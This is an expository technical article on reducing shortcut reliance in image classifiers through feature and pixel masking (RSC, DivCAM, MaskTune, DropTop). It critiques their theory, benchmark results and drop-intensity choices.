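Guo and colleagues found that the additional classifier could identify the style fairly well from any layer, not just the last, so DomainDrop masks a randomly chosen layer at each step. The method needs a style label for every training image, which is much less work than marking backgrounds by hand but more than RSC requires. It also misses shortcuts that work in every style. If dogs are recognisable by their legs in photographs, paintings and cartoons alike, the leg channels don't reveal the style, so DomainDrop doesn't target them.

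Recent work on medical images goes further by grouping the channels before training, so the groups don't have to be inferred from activations or gradients. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives a network the original image together with channels from a separate feature extractor, and masks these inputs during training. Without masking, the network depended heavily on the image channels, and removing them at test time caused large drops in accuracy on several datasets. Training with masks reduced this dependence.

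### The pooling flaw

Spatial RSC has a problem that the list of steps above hides. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, noticed that the method as published cannot rank positions in a standard ResNet. These networks average each channel over all positions right after the layer that RSC masks. Let Z_k(i, j) be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and w_k that channel's weight for the true class. Then the score and its gradient are

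score = Σ_k w_k × (1/49) Σ_(i,j) Z_k(i, j) + constant

∂score / ∂Z_k(i, j) = w_k / 49

The right-hand side of the second line does not depend on position, because every position has the same effect on the average. A change in a patch of sky moves the score as much as an equal change in the bird's head. After averaging over channels, all 49 positions have the same value, so there is no top third to hide. Schmidt's formula for the mask sets every position at or above the cut-off to zero, so this tie would erase the whole map. A program that broke ties differently would hide arbitrary positions.

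According to Schmidt, the official code avoids the problem, although the paper doesn't mention it. The code takes the gradient with respect to the features of the preceding convolutional layer, averages it over channels, and halves the height and width of the result to fit the last map. More convolutions and nonlinear steps lie between that earlier layer and the score, so the gradient does differ across its positions. The code then ranks positions by the averaged gradient and uses the ranking to mask the last map.

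The workaround is sensible, but it takes the ranking from one layer and applies the mask to another, which is not the method in the paper. Huang and colleagues also revised the code later, to reduce fluctuations between computing environments and make it work the same way across architectures. So it is hard to know exactly which ranking produced the published figures for spatial masking. Channel masking doesn't have this flaw, since the weights w_k differ between channels.

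Schmidt's own method, DivCAM, solves the problem differently, by using a class activation map, a standard tool for showing which parts of an image support a prediction. It first averages the gradient over positions, as in channel masking, to get one value g_k per channel. It then combines these values with the activations at each position:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k g_k × Z_k(i, j))

DivCAM hides the positions where the map M is highest. Even if every position has the same gradient, M varies because the activations do. In a ResNet, M is proportional to what each position contributes to the class score, apart from the cut-off at zero. An absent beak contributes nothing, and strong edges with a small weight contribute little. In Schmidt's illustrations, the map for a giraffe is concentrated on the neck early in training and on the torso near the end, after the masks have repeatedly hidden the neck.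 These are only a few selected pictures, but they show the intended effect on a local cue.

Schmidt also notes that a feature covering a small area has a low average after pooling, even if its peak is high, and that training often compensates with a larger weight. Ranking channels by gradient would then favour small features, such as beaks, over large backgrounds. In the two-feature classifier, the ranking would instead favour the larger feature, because it also acquires the larger weight. Which effect dominates probably depends on the network and how long it has trained.

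### How much does the theory explain?

Huang and colleagues also derive a generalisation bound, which limits how much higher the error can be in a new domain than in training. Written out, it is

gap ≤ (2ξ(p) + 1) × √(2(log(2|Θ|) + log(2/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, |Θ| is the number of classifiers that training can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term specific to RSC, ξ(p), measures how much the loss changes when the mask hides the top p% of features. If ξ(p) is zero, the bound is the usual one for test images that come from the same source as the training images. If ξ(p) is 0.5, the bound is twice as large. The bound is therefore smallest for a classifier that does equally well with and without its most influential features.

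The derivation treats the feature map as a fixed input, so the guarantee covers only the layers above it. In a ResNet-18, that is a single linear layer. But RSC updates the whole network, in the hope that the earlier layers will learn new features when the old ones are hidden. The bound does not cover that process. At most, it describes how the last layer redistributes its weights over existing features.

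It also assumes that some features predict the label in every domain. This is reasonable for PACS, particularly if the network starts from weights trained on ImageNet, as in the experiments of Michalkiewicz and colleagues. But much of the argument depends on this assumption. For any fixed ξ(p), the right-hand side approaches zero as n grows. Yet a classifier that relies on the sky to recognise birds would not get better at recognising a caged bird if it were trained on a million more photographs of birds in the sky. Since the bound still implies that the gap vanishes, the protection must come from the assumption about the features, not from the amount of data or the mask.

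Huang and colleagues also show that the difference between the loss with the mask and the loss without it shrinks at every step if the learning rate is small and hiding the top features raises the loss. Suppose the loss is 1.0 with the mask and 0.5 without it. RSC trains on the masked features, and one step might lower the masked loss to 0.9. If the ratio between the two losses stays at 2, the unmasked loss falls to 0.45, and the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45. In real training the ratio can change, because the features change and RSC chooses a new mask at each step. Masking can also fail to raise the loss, as it did when the mask hid the beak of a bird that was facing away.

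In the PACS experiment, the difference between the loss with and without the mask shrank steadily after the first pass through the data. This means that the network came to depend less on the features that RSC hid, but the features it still used need not be core features. If sky fills 30 of the 49 positions, a mask that hides 16 positions leaves at least 14 showing sky. A network that recognises birds by the sky could then have almost the same loss with and without the mask, and so score well on ξ(p), without having learned anything about birds.

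## What if the image itself is masked after training?

DropTop and RSC apply a new mask at every training step, while the network's features are still changing. MaskTune, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies its masks after ordinary training has finished. It has four steps.

1. Train the network on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Compute a saliency map for each training image, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. MaskTune uses xGradCAM, which combines activations and gradients at a chosen layer, much as DivCAM does.
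3. Mark the places where the map is more than two standard deviations above its mean. Enlarge this mask to the size of the image and set the marked pixels to zero, which turns them black.
4. Fine-tune the same network on the masked images for one epoch (one pass through the training set) at a low learning rate.

The map explains the network's predicted class, whereas RSC always uses the true class. The difference matters for exceptions in the training set, such as a waterbird over land that the network misclassifies as a landbird. The map should then highlight the land, because the land supported the wrong answer.

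### Why only one epoch?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that a high learning rate, or more than one epoch, made the network forget useful features learned in the first step. They don't analyse the cause, but a likely one is that masked features no longer affect the loss, so nothing stops the updates from overwriting them. Because features in a deep network share weights, an update that helps to recognise a bird by its feet can also change the response to its head. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest reusing the last learning rate of the original training. In their experiment with handwritten digits, that would be 0.00125, the rate reached after 100 epochs of ordinary training and an eighth of the starting rate.

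Some forgetting is probably necessary, though. In the two-feature classifier, ordinary training ended with a weight of 1.5 on the background (size 3) and 0.5 on the shape (size 1). If fine-tuning hides the background, its weight gets no gradient and stays at 1.5. The shape's weight then has to exceed 4.5 to classify an image with the opposite background correctly. At the same learning rate, reaching 4.5 takes about six times as long as the original training. Fine-tuning for as long as the original training raises the shape's weight only to 2.7, so the score for that image is still −1.8.

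A real network may need much less, because it has often learned the core features but gives them too little weight. Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this on Waterbirds in *Decompose-and-Compose*. They used DFR, an existing method that retrains only the last layer, on data balanced so that the background no longer predicts the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3%, so the earlier layers must already have represented the birds quite well.

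### The results from 2022

The first test of MaskTune used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, split into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. In training, a small blue square appeared in the top left corner of 99% of the images in the first class and 1% of those in the second. In the biased test set, the square appeared on every image of the second class and none of the first, so a network that relied on it would get nearly everything wrong. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy. A control that masked randomly placed square areas, up to half the image's width, reached 59.1%.

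This is strong evidence that targeting matters, but the setting is favourable. The shortcut is small, always in the same place and far from the digit. MNIST digits also have a black background, so a blacked-out square blends in.

The results on photographs, all with a ResNet-50 except that the architecture for full ImageNet isn't specified, are more modest in most cases.

| Test | Ordinary training | MaskTune |
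|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2% | 78.0% |
| CelebA, average | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Corrected Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Corrected Waterbirds, average | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet-9, object only | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet-9, random background | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet-9, original images | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Full ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.2% |

The largest gain is on CelebA, and MaskTune achieved it without group labels, which identify, for example, whether an image shows a blond man. Many competing methods need these labels, at least to choose their settings. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second time with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong, reached 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them.

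On Waterbirds, much of the improvement came from repairing the dataset. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Some species were mislabelled because their names were similar. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed the ambiguous images and corrected the labels, which raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from about 60% to 80.8%. MaskTune added another 5.6 points.

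On ImageNet-9, the background gap shrank only from 14.2 to 12.5 points, so the fine-tuned network still depended heavily on backgrounds. The comparison uses baseline figures from Xiao and colleagues, not a new run. None of the tests on photographs includes a random-mask control, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from choosing what to mask.

The full ImageNet test was meant to show that MaskTune does little harm when nobody knows whether the data contain a shortcut. Average accuracy fell by 0.6 points, while accuracy on the class "projectile, missile" rose from 25% to 80%. But ImageNet also has a nearly identical class called "missile", so part of that rise may come from predictions moving from one class to the other.

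### What the propositions prove

Proposition 1 in the MaskTune paper assumes that training always finds the least complex model with zero loss on the training data. If the fine-tuned model also has zero loss on those data, then

C(final) ≥ C(initial)

where C is any measure of complexity. The proof is short. The fine-tuned model was already among the candidates in the first round, and training chose the other one, so the fine-tuned model cannot be simpler.

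This argument applies regardless of what the mask hid. The inequality holds for any model with zero loss, including one fine-tuned with random masks and one that has memorised the training images. It holds even if fine-tuning changes nothing, since the two complexities may be equal. A network that recognises birds by the sky may become more complex by also learning to use branches, which is consistent with the proposition, but it still doesn't use any core feature.

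Another MNIST experiment by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, with two planted coloured patches instead of one, shows how this can happen. Accuracy on the biased test set was 18.6% after ordinary training and only 24.7% after one round of MaskTune, presumably because the network switched to the second patch. A second round, which added new masks to the old ones, raised accuracy to 97.0%. When each round instead applied its masks to the original images, accuracy never exceeded 31%, because the patch hidden in the previous round was visible again.

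The main experiments use a single round to save time. With photographs, nobody knows how many rounds are needed. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked images, but by then the masks may have hidden the core features too. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others.

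Proposition 2 is more informative and compares two linear models, one trained with a feature and one without it, when there are enough features to fit the training data perfectly. The models agree on a new image exactly when that feature has the value one would predict from the other features, based on the training data. In the two-feature classifier, the background value is always three times the shape value during training. An image with the opposite background breaks this relation, so the models disagree.

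Disagreement between the networks can therefore serve as a warning. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the probabilities from the original and fine-tuned networks and decline to classify an image if the product is too low. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, declining about 10% of the images reduced the error from 8.96% to 4.74%. One-sided prediction, a method designed for this purpose, reached 4.67%. Disagreement doesn't show which network is right, though, and the networks may still agree if both rely on shortcuts that still occur together, such as sky and branches.

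### MaskTune as a baseline in later work

MaskTune has become a common baseline, but many of the MaskTune results in later papers are copied from earlier ones. *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025) takes its MaskTune results from earlier papers, and the same numbers appear in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) adds some new MaskTune runs.

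These papers use MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, in addition to Waterbirds and CelebA. In the usual version, the training images show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images have other backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, first for ordinary training and then for MaskTune.

| Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
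| Noohdani and colleagues | 70.8%, 86.4% | 41.7%, 79.4% | 61.3%, 66.3% |
| *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* | 74.6%, 86.4% | 42.2%, 78.0% | 67.0%, 66.3% |
| Hakemi and colleagues | 75.3%, 86.4% | 48.8%, 78.0% | 62.1%, 66.3% |
| *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* | –, 86.4% | –, 78.0% | –, 72.3% (different split) |

The Waterbirds column is misleading. The 86.4% comes from the corrected dataset, where ordinary training reached 80.8%, so the gain is 5.6 points. The much lower figures for ordinary training in this table probably come from the original dataset, and comparing the 86.4% with them makes the gain look like 11 to 16 points. Noohdani and colleagues mark their MaskTune figure as a reproduction, but it matches the 2022 result, including the standard deviations.

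Their CelebA run looks new, and it supports the original finding. But it used class-balanced data, and only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond. Balancing the classes could by itself improve accuracy on blond men, so we can't credit masking with the whole rise from 41.7% to 79.4%. On MetaShift, the 5.0-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of MaskTune's own result (6.3 points).

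Noohdani and colleagues also tested MaskTune on Dominoes, which, like the images of Shah and colleagues, pairs vehicles with handwritten zeros and ones. Here the digit matches the vehicle in only 90% of the training images. MaskTune reached a worst-group accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training.

This is surprising, because MaskTune should work well on Dominoes. Using xGradCAM, Noohdani and colleagues found that the digit was more salient than the vehicle, so the masks should have mostly hidden the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the bird was more salient than the background. They confirmed the difference with their own method, which combines parts of two images into new training examples. Worst-group validation accuracy was 88.4% on Waterbirds and 19.6% on Dominoes when the method treated the most salient part as the object, and 22.6% and 89.2% when it treated that part as the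 shortcut.

So MaskTune failed where saliency pointed to the shortcut, and may have helped on Waterbirds by hiding parts of the birds. Noohdani and colleagues don't explain the drop on Dominoes, but perhaps the masks left enough of each digit for the classifier to tell a zero from a one.

Saliency maps may also be a poor guide to what a network uses. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira et al., 2026) argues that such maps reflect how prominent a feature is rather than how much information it carries about the label. If this is true of xGradCAM, MaskTune will tend to mask whatever stands out in an image.

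Newer methods generally score higher, although the comparisons are uneven. Hakemi and colleagues change a single weight in the trained network and report 93.2% on Waterbirds, 84.9% on CelebA and 78.3% on MetaShift, but their method requires knowing the shortcut. The method in the *Dual-Branch* paper reaches 90.8%, 91.8% and 82.2% on the same datasets. It uses a vision transformer and selects the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy in validation. MaskTune's copied Waterbirds and CelebA figures come from a ResNet-50 and were obtained without group labels.

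Whether masking helps also seems to depend on more than the dataset. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) studies a different masking method, MARS, in compressed versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Relative to the same model without MARS, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds but fell by 19.6% on CelebA, where MaskTune gained most.

### Pixels or features?

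Blacking out pixels removes them before any layer can process them. Masking a position in a late feature map can leave information about it in neighbouring positions, because each position draws on a large part of the image. But MaskTune's masks are no more precise than the saliency map they come from, and a map from the last layer of a ResNet-50 is as coarse as the grid in spatial RSC.

Blacking out part of a photograph also adds a new visual feature. Because the mask depends on the predicted class, its position or shape may predict the label, and the network could learn that instead of the object. Zeros are common in a ResNet's feature maps, so a mask probably stands out less there.

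Image generators can avoid the holes that masking leaves. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the object and generate four new backgrounds for each training image. They then train the network to represent the same object similarly against different backgrounds. With group labels, this reached 92.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. Unlike MaskTune, the method requires knowing in advance that the shortcut is in the background.

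MaskTune is also fast, because it computes each mask only once. On Waterbirds, *Decompose-and-Compose* reports 6.5 minutes for MaskTune and 58 for JTT, not counting the initial training. However, the masks stay the same if the network starts relying on a second shortcut during fine-tuning, whereas DropTop and RSC can respond at the next step.

Like spatial RSC, MaskTune needs the shortcut and the object to be in different places. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how separate the two remain in a network's features. They replaced either the photograph or the digit in Dominoes images with one from another image and recorded how much the last feature map changed. Most of the 512 channels responded to both parts, but individual positions often responded almost entirely to one. Dropping a channel would therefore remove core and shortcut features together, while a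 spatial mask could separate them.

In Coloured MNIST, the shortcut is the digit's colour, so it overlaps completely with the digit's shape. The *Dual-Branch* paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 2.2% for MaskTune on this dataset.

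## How much should be dropped?

Even when the shortcut and the object are in different places, the mask has to be the right size. A small mask leaves most of a large background visible, while a large one also hides the object. Suppose sky covers 37 of the 49 positions in a network's last feature map, a bird covers the other 12, and three out of four hidden positions fall on sky. A mask large enough to cover all of the sky would also cover the whole bird.

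A local cue is easier to hide. If a dog's legs cover three positions, masking four can hide them and leave most of the dog visible. The best drop intensity therefore depends on how large the shortcut is and how accurately the ranking finds it. Usually nobody knows either in advance.

### The measured curves

In *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, Huang and colleagues say that a smaller p gives a lower training error but a larger gap between training and test error. They tested six values of p on PACS, with spatial masks on half the images in each batch. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each value.

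| Share of positions hidden | Sketch | Photo | Average of four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.59 | 96.28 | 79.94 |
| 13.7% | 77.12 | 96.36 | 82.84 |
| 20.0% | 77.83 | 96.25 | 83.18 |
| 25.0% | 78.12 | 96.06 | 83.46 |
| 33.3% | 78.89 | 95.82 | 83.95 |
| 50.0% | 77.56 | 95.61 | 82.91 |
| 66.7% | 76.24 | 95.16 | 81.97 |

Average accuracy peaks at 33.3% but varies by only about one point between 20% and 50%, and even hiding two thirds of the map beats hiding nothing. Accuracy on photographs, however, falls steadily as the mask grows, and the smallest mask is barely better than none. So p = 33.3% is a compromise between photographs and the styles that benefit from heavy masking.

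Huang and colleagues chose the settings for their main experiments using these accuracies, which were measured on the styles left out of training. Someone who expects images in an unknown style can't choose p this way. It would be fairer to hold out one of the training styles and tune p on it, though the best value for one new style may not suit another.

Kim and colleagues varied DropTop's total drop ratio γ, which includes both top-ranked and randomly chosen positions. They tested these ratios with experience replay and with DER++, a variant that also trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs. They chose a γ of 5%. Average accuracy began to fall above 7.5%, and DropTop's benefit was gone at 17.5%.

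Much of this decline may come from random dropping rather than from hiding too many of the strongest features, because the drop intensity κ started at 5% throughout. On a map of 1,024 positions, a γ of 17.5% hides about 179, of which only 51 are top-ranked at the start and the other 128 are random. When Kim and colleagues varied the starting value of κ instead, accuracy stayed high over a wide range.

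MaskTune doesn't mask a fixed percentage of each image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried setting the masking threshold at the mean of each image's saliency map and at one, two and three standard deviations above it. The two lowest thresholds removed a large part of the image, and the highest removed very little. They chose two standard deviations because it generally worked better, but they give no accuracy figures for the alternatives.

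At most a fifth of the values in any map can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean (Cantelli's inequality), so this threshold can hide no more than nine positions on a 7 by 7 map. A large, evenly salient shortcut can even be left entirely unmasked. If 20 positions of sky have the same high value and the other 29 are zero, the sky is only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so MaskTune hides none of it. A threshold of one standard deviation would hide all 20 positions. Real saliency maps are less even, but this may be one reason why MaskTune reduced the background gap on ImageNet-9 so little.

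### Why the percentages are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that the best share lies somewhere between 5% and 33%. But the methods count different things.

| | DropTop | RSC | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mask hides | Positions in the first feature map | Positions or channels in the last feature map | Pixels |
| Grid used for ranking | 32 by 32 for small images | 7 by 7 | Usually 7 by 7 in a ResNet-50 |
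| Chosen amount | 5%, about 51 positions | 33.3%, about 16 positions | Values above mean + 2 standard deviations, at most 9 positions |
| Images masked | All | A third of each batch | All, for one epoch |

RSC's figure looks less extreme once the batch percentage is included, because hiding a third of the features in a third of the images removes about 11% of the features in a batch. Changing the batch percentage made little difference. With p at 33.3%, Huang and colleagues measured 83.95% accuracy when they masked half the images, 84.17% for a third and 83.78% for a quarter. Masking the images with the highest loss worked slightly better than choosing images at random. Leaving some images unmasked probably allows a larger p, because the network still trains regularly on the features that the masks hide. Choe and Shim's localisation network lost accuracy when they applied its mask at every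 step.

The layer matters much more than the batch percentage. The supplement to *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* applies the same settings to different parts of a ResNet-18. Accuracy is 85.15% when the last block is masked, 81.33% when the block before it is masked, and 83.19% when both are. Compared with no masking, masking the last block raises accuracy by 5.2 points, and masking the earlier block raises it by 1.4. The earlier block might do better with a smaller p, but the supplement doesn't test this.

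One possible reason is that a mask in an early layer disturbs everything after it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Dropout*, studied this for random dropout in super-resolution, where a network reconstructs a sharp image from a blurred or noisy one. The rescaling in ordinary dropout keeps the mean of the values the same in training and testing, but not their variance, which is higher in training. For a dropout rate r, the relative excess is

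excess variance = r / (1 − r) × (μ² / σ² + 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature. The first factor is 0.05 at a rate of 5%, 0.5 at 33.3% and 2 at 66.7%, so the mismatch grows much faster than the rate. The nonlinear steps that follow turn the difference in variance into a difference in mean, and the mismatch accumulates from layer to layer. Just before the final layer, there is no nonlinear step left to do this.

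DropTop and RSC don't choose features at random, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but it fits the general pattern that a far larger share of the last feature map can be dropped than of the first. Xu and colleagues also let the network learn the dropout strength for each block. The network gradually reduced dropout in every block, fastest in the early ones, so the tolerable amount also changes during training.

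The best amount probably varies between architectures as well. Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing for each dataset and architecture which layers to freeze or slow down, and it seems sensible to choose masks the same way. In a small vision transformer that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the first and last of six blocks each accounted for about 0.1% of the shortcut's encoding, while the four middle blocks accounted for 25% to 49% each. A percentage tuned for the first layer of a ResNet may be of little use in such a network.

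DropTop's 2% may also be too little for a transformer. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, removing more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, raised a trained ViT-B/16's accuracy by up to 1.2 points.

The best amount to drop is quite different in other uses of masking. *LeVJEPA* (2026) trains a ViT-B/16 on video without labels and drops most of the tokens in each clip. A classifier trained on the resulting features reached 33.9% accuracy on ImageNet when pretraining used every token, and 47.6% when it dropped 95% of them. On Something-Something-v2, a collection of videos of people handling objects, heavy dropping reduced accuracy, but longer training made up for the loss. Longer training isn't an option in online continual learning, because the network sees most images only once.

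*SaliencyDecor* (2026) masks the least salient features instead of the most salient, to make a network's saliency maps clearer. On CIFAR-10, masking 25% gave the best accuracy, but masking 75% did slightly better than masking 50% (94.96% against 94.75%). This uneven pattern suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are mostly noise, and the same is probably true of such differences between RSC's batch percentages.

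### How DropTop adjusts the intensity

DropTop adjusts κ separately for each class, on the assumption that the extent of the shortcut differs between classes and changes as the network learns. Kim and colleagues call this adaptive intensity shifting.

1. Take the current κ and form a lower value, 0.9κ, and a higher one, κ/0.9.
2. Train with the lower value for three iterations, then with the higher value for three, and keep alternating. An iteration is one update of the network's weights.
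3. After every three iterations, compute the loss on the stored examples of the class and record how much it has fallen since the previous measurement.
4. Once there are ten readings for each value, compare the two sets with a t-test, which estimates whether the difference between their means is larger than chance would produce.
5. If one value reduced the loss significantly more at the 5% level, make it the new κ. Otherwise leave κ unchanged.

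Twenty readings at three iterations each take 60 iterations, so κ can change at most once in that time. If the lower value wins twice in a row, κ goes from 5% to 4.5% after 60 iterations and to 4.05% after 120. (The pseudocode differs slightly from the formula in the text. After the first fall it compares 4.05% with 4.5%, not with 5%.)

The stream is short, which limits how far κ can move. Split CIFAR-10 has five tasks of 10,000 images each. At 32 new images per iteration, a task lasts about 312 iterations, enough for five tests. For a class in the last task, κ can therefore fall no lower than about 3%, even if every test favours the lower value. A class in the first task gets about 26 tests over the whole stream.

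Changing κ does not change the total number of hidden positions, because DropTop fills the rest of γ with randomly chosen ones. Kim and colleagues added these random positions because a varying share of missing features would keep changing the distribution of inputs to later layers and could make training unstable. Keeping the total fixed also makes the comparison between the two values of κ cleaner.

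κ cannot exceed γ, and both start at 5% for experience replay, DER++ and one other method, so κ can only fall at first. The first test would compare 4.5% with 5.6%, but the limit lowers the higher value to 5%. On a map of 1,024 positions, the mask for 5% hides 51 top-ranked positions, and the mask for 4.5% hides 46 top-ranked positions and five random ones. Those five positions must have a tiny effect on the loss after three updates, and ten readings per value may often be too few to detect it.

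κ starts at 0.5% with GSS and ASER, two methods that choose stored examples more selectively. At that value, DropTop hides about five top-ranked positions and 46 random ones. Raising κ to 5% would take 22 consecutive increases, or 1,320 of the roughly 1,560 iterations in Split CIFAR-10. Most of the hidden positions are therefore random for much of the training.

### Can training loss reveal a shortcut?

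The less obvious assumption is that a faster fall in the loss indicates a better mask. A shortcut also lowers the loss on training images, usually quickly, so hiding it should slow the fall. The t-test would then favour hiding less.

Kim and colleagues argue that a better choice of intensity improves training performance. If the top-ranked features are mostly shortcuts, hiding more of them should help the network use the useful features that remain, and the loss should fall faster. Hiding them should slow learning if they are mostly useful. They measure the loss on stored examples instead of the current batch to get a signal that generalises better.

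The two-feature classifier from earlier, with a background of size 3 and a shape of size 1, shows when this can work. The table shows how one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the loss on complete images. In the first row, training has just begun. In the other two, the classifier has already learned the first task, with weights of 1.5 on the background and 0.5 on the shape, and then trains on new images with the opposite background.

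| Loss measured on | Background visible in training | Background hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| First-task images, at the start | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
| New images with the opposite background | 4.02 → 3.07 | 4.02 → 3.98 |
| Stored images from the first task | 0.0067 → 0.0147 | 0.0067 → 0.0065 |

During the first task, the loss falls about nine times as much when the shortcut is visible, so the rule would hide less of it. The new images in the second row lead to the same mistake. Only the stored images from the earlier task support hiding the background, because learning the background's new meaning interferes with the old one.

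Stored examples can therefore reveal a shortcut when it conflicts with a later task. If a network recognises birds by the sky and then has to learn vehicles, some of which are aircraft, its loss on the stored bird pictures can reveal the problem. Stored examples don't help with a shortcut that stays reliable throughout the stream. If fish always appear in water and nothing else does, the stored fish appear in water too, and using the water lowers their loss. Ordinary training on a single fixed dataset has no earlier tasks to cause a conflict, so there is little reason to expect this part of DropTop to work there.

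The same problem would arise in the setting that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse, where a shortcut with almost no exceptions suppresses the true signal. The loss on stored examples with the same correlation would not favour that signal.

Using a separate κ for each class causes another problem. In the aircraft example, the network needs to stop using the sky in the vehicle pictures, which depends on the κ for vehicles. But the problem shows up in the loss on stored birds, which adjusts the κ for birds. The loss on stored vehicles may well be lower when the sky is left visible. Since all classes appear to switch between lower and higher values of κ on the same schedule, the test for birds is also affected by changes in how the vehicle pictures are masked. A higher κ for birds could still help by reducing the network's reliance on the sky for that class, but it addresses only part of the conflict.

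The short measurement period may add to the bias. Three iterations are enough to show how quickly the network benefits from an easy cue, but probably not how much it gains later from learning a harder one. In the learned dropout of Xu and colleagues, the network adjusted the amount of dropout to fit the training images and moved steadily towards none. The method still had some use because the dropout had already affected the earlier part of training, but the adjustments did not optimise for generalisation.

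ImageNet-9 would allow a direct test of DropTop's signal because its annotations show which positions are background. If the signal works, κ should rise for classes whose top-ranked positions are mostly background and fall for the others. Kim and colleagues use the annotations to illustrate this in a few histograms, but don't use them to measure how often κ moves in the right direction.

*BiasPruner* (2024), a continual-learning method for medical images, first trains a network for each task to fit the easiest features quickly. It then scores each unit by how much its activations contribute to the shortcut in each class, averages the scores over classes, and removes the highest-scoring units before fine-tuning the rest. This estimates what the network learns first more directly than comparing losses does. The method still assumes that the easiest features are the shortcuts, and someone still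 has to choose how many units to remove.

### Checks on the adjustment

When one network alternates between two values of κ, the effect of one value can carry over into the readings for the other. Kim and colleagues tested this on Split CIFAR-10 by training two networks, one with the lower value and one with the higher. This separates the effects but uses too much memory for online continual learning. The one-network and two-network versions made the same adjustment 82.1% of the time and reached nearly the same accuracy, 61.0% and 61.5% respectively.

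The 82.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often κ stayed the same. If the loss readings were pure noise, the t-test would still lower κ in about 5% of cases, raise it in another 5%, and leave it unchanged in the remaining 90%. Two independent tests would then agree in 0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05² of cases, or 81.5%. The reported agreement is therefore almost exactly what chance would produce if it includes decisions to leave κ unchanged, but much better than chance if it counts only the cases in which κ moved. In either case, the check tests whether one network can replace two. Both versions use the same loss signal, so they could agree and both be wrong about where the shortcuts are.

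Better evidence for the adjustment comes from replacing the separate values with one κ shared by all classes. With experience replay on Split CIFAR-10, this lowered DropTop's average accuracy from 61.0% to about 57.6%. It also raised forgetting, the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks after the network learns later ones, from 37.6 to 42.7 points. Experience replay without any mask has an accuracy of 55.4% and forgetting of 39.9 points, so the shared κ kept less than half of DropTop's accuracy gain and led to more forgetting than using no mask.

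Sharing one value of κ probably wouldn't do so much harm if the separate values only moved at random. Each loss reading for a shared κ even uses more stored examples. The memory for Split CIFAR-10 holds 500 images, which leaves about 50 per class by the end. However, the comparison covers only one dataset and one replay method, and it is hard to reconcile with the flat curve for the starting value of κ. Kim and colleagues suggest that the curve is flat because the adjustment corrects a poor start, but with at most five changes in the last task, it can't correct a very poor one.

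Adjusting κ also requires choosing a step factor and how long to run each value. Accuracy stayed high with step factors above 0.85 and peaked at 0.9, the value Kim and colleagues chose. It was also stable when each value of κ ran for at least three iterations, but shorter periods made the readings inconsistent. Averaged over all the replay methods, adjusting κ improved accuracy by less than one point compared with keeping it fixed. A fixed κ is therefore a reasonable starting point for masking on a new dataset, provided that users compare several values on images without the shortcut.

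## Is it better to remove features or only weaken them?

The drop intensity sets how many features a mask affects, but not how strongly it affects them. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, so it removes the chosen features completely. A soft mask contains values between zero and one, so it only weakens them. DropTop uses a hard mask, but Kim and colleagues also tested a soft one. It selects the same top-ranked positions and gives each of them the multiplier

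M(i, j) = rank(i, j) / n

where n is the number of selected positions and the strongest has rank 1. All other positions keep a multiplier of 1.

With 51 selected positions, the soft mask keeps 1/51 of the strongest activation, or about 2%. It keeps about 4% of the second strongest, and so on up to the weakest, which it leaves unchanged. The average multiplier is (n + 1) / 2n, or about 51%, so the soft mask removes the equivalent of 25 positions, while the hard mask removes all 51.

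The multipliers depend on the rank of the activations, not their size. In the grid with the bird against the sky, the four highest fused values are 32, 27, 24 and 24, so their multipliers are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At the strongest position, the pair 7, 1 in the first feature map becomes 1.75, 0.25. The two sky positions are tied at 24, but one loses a quarter of its value and the other loses nothing.

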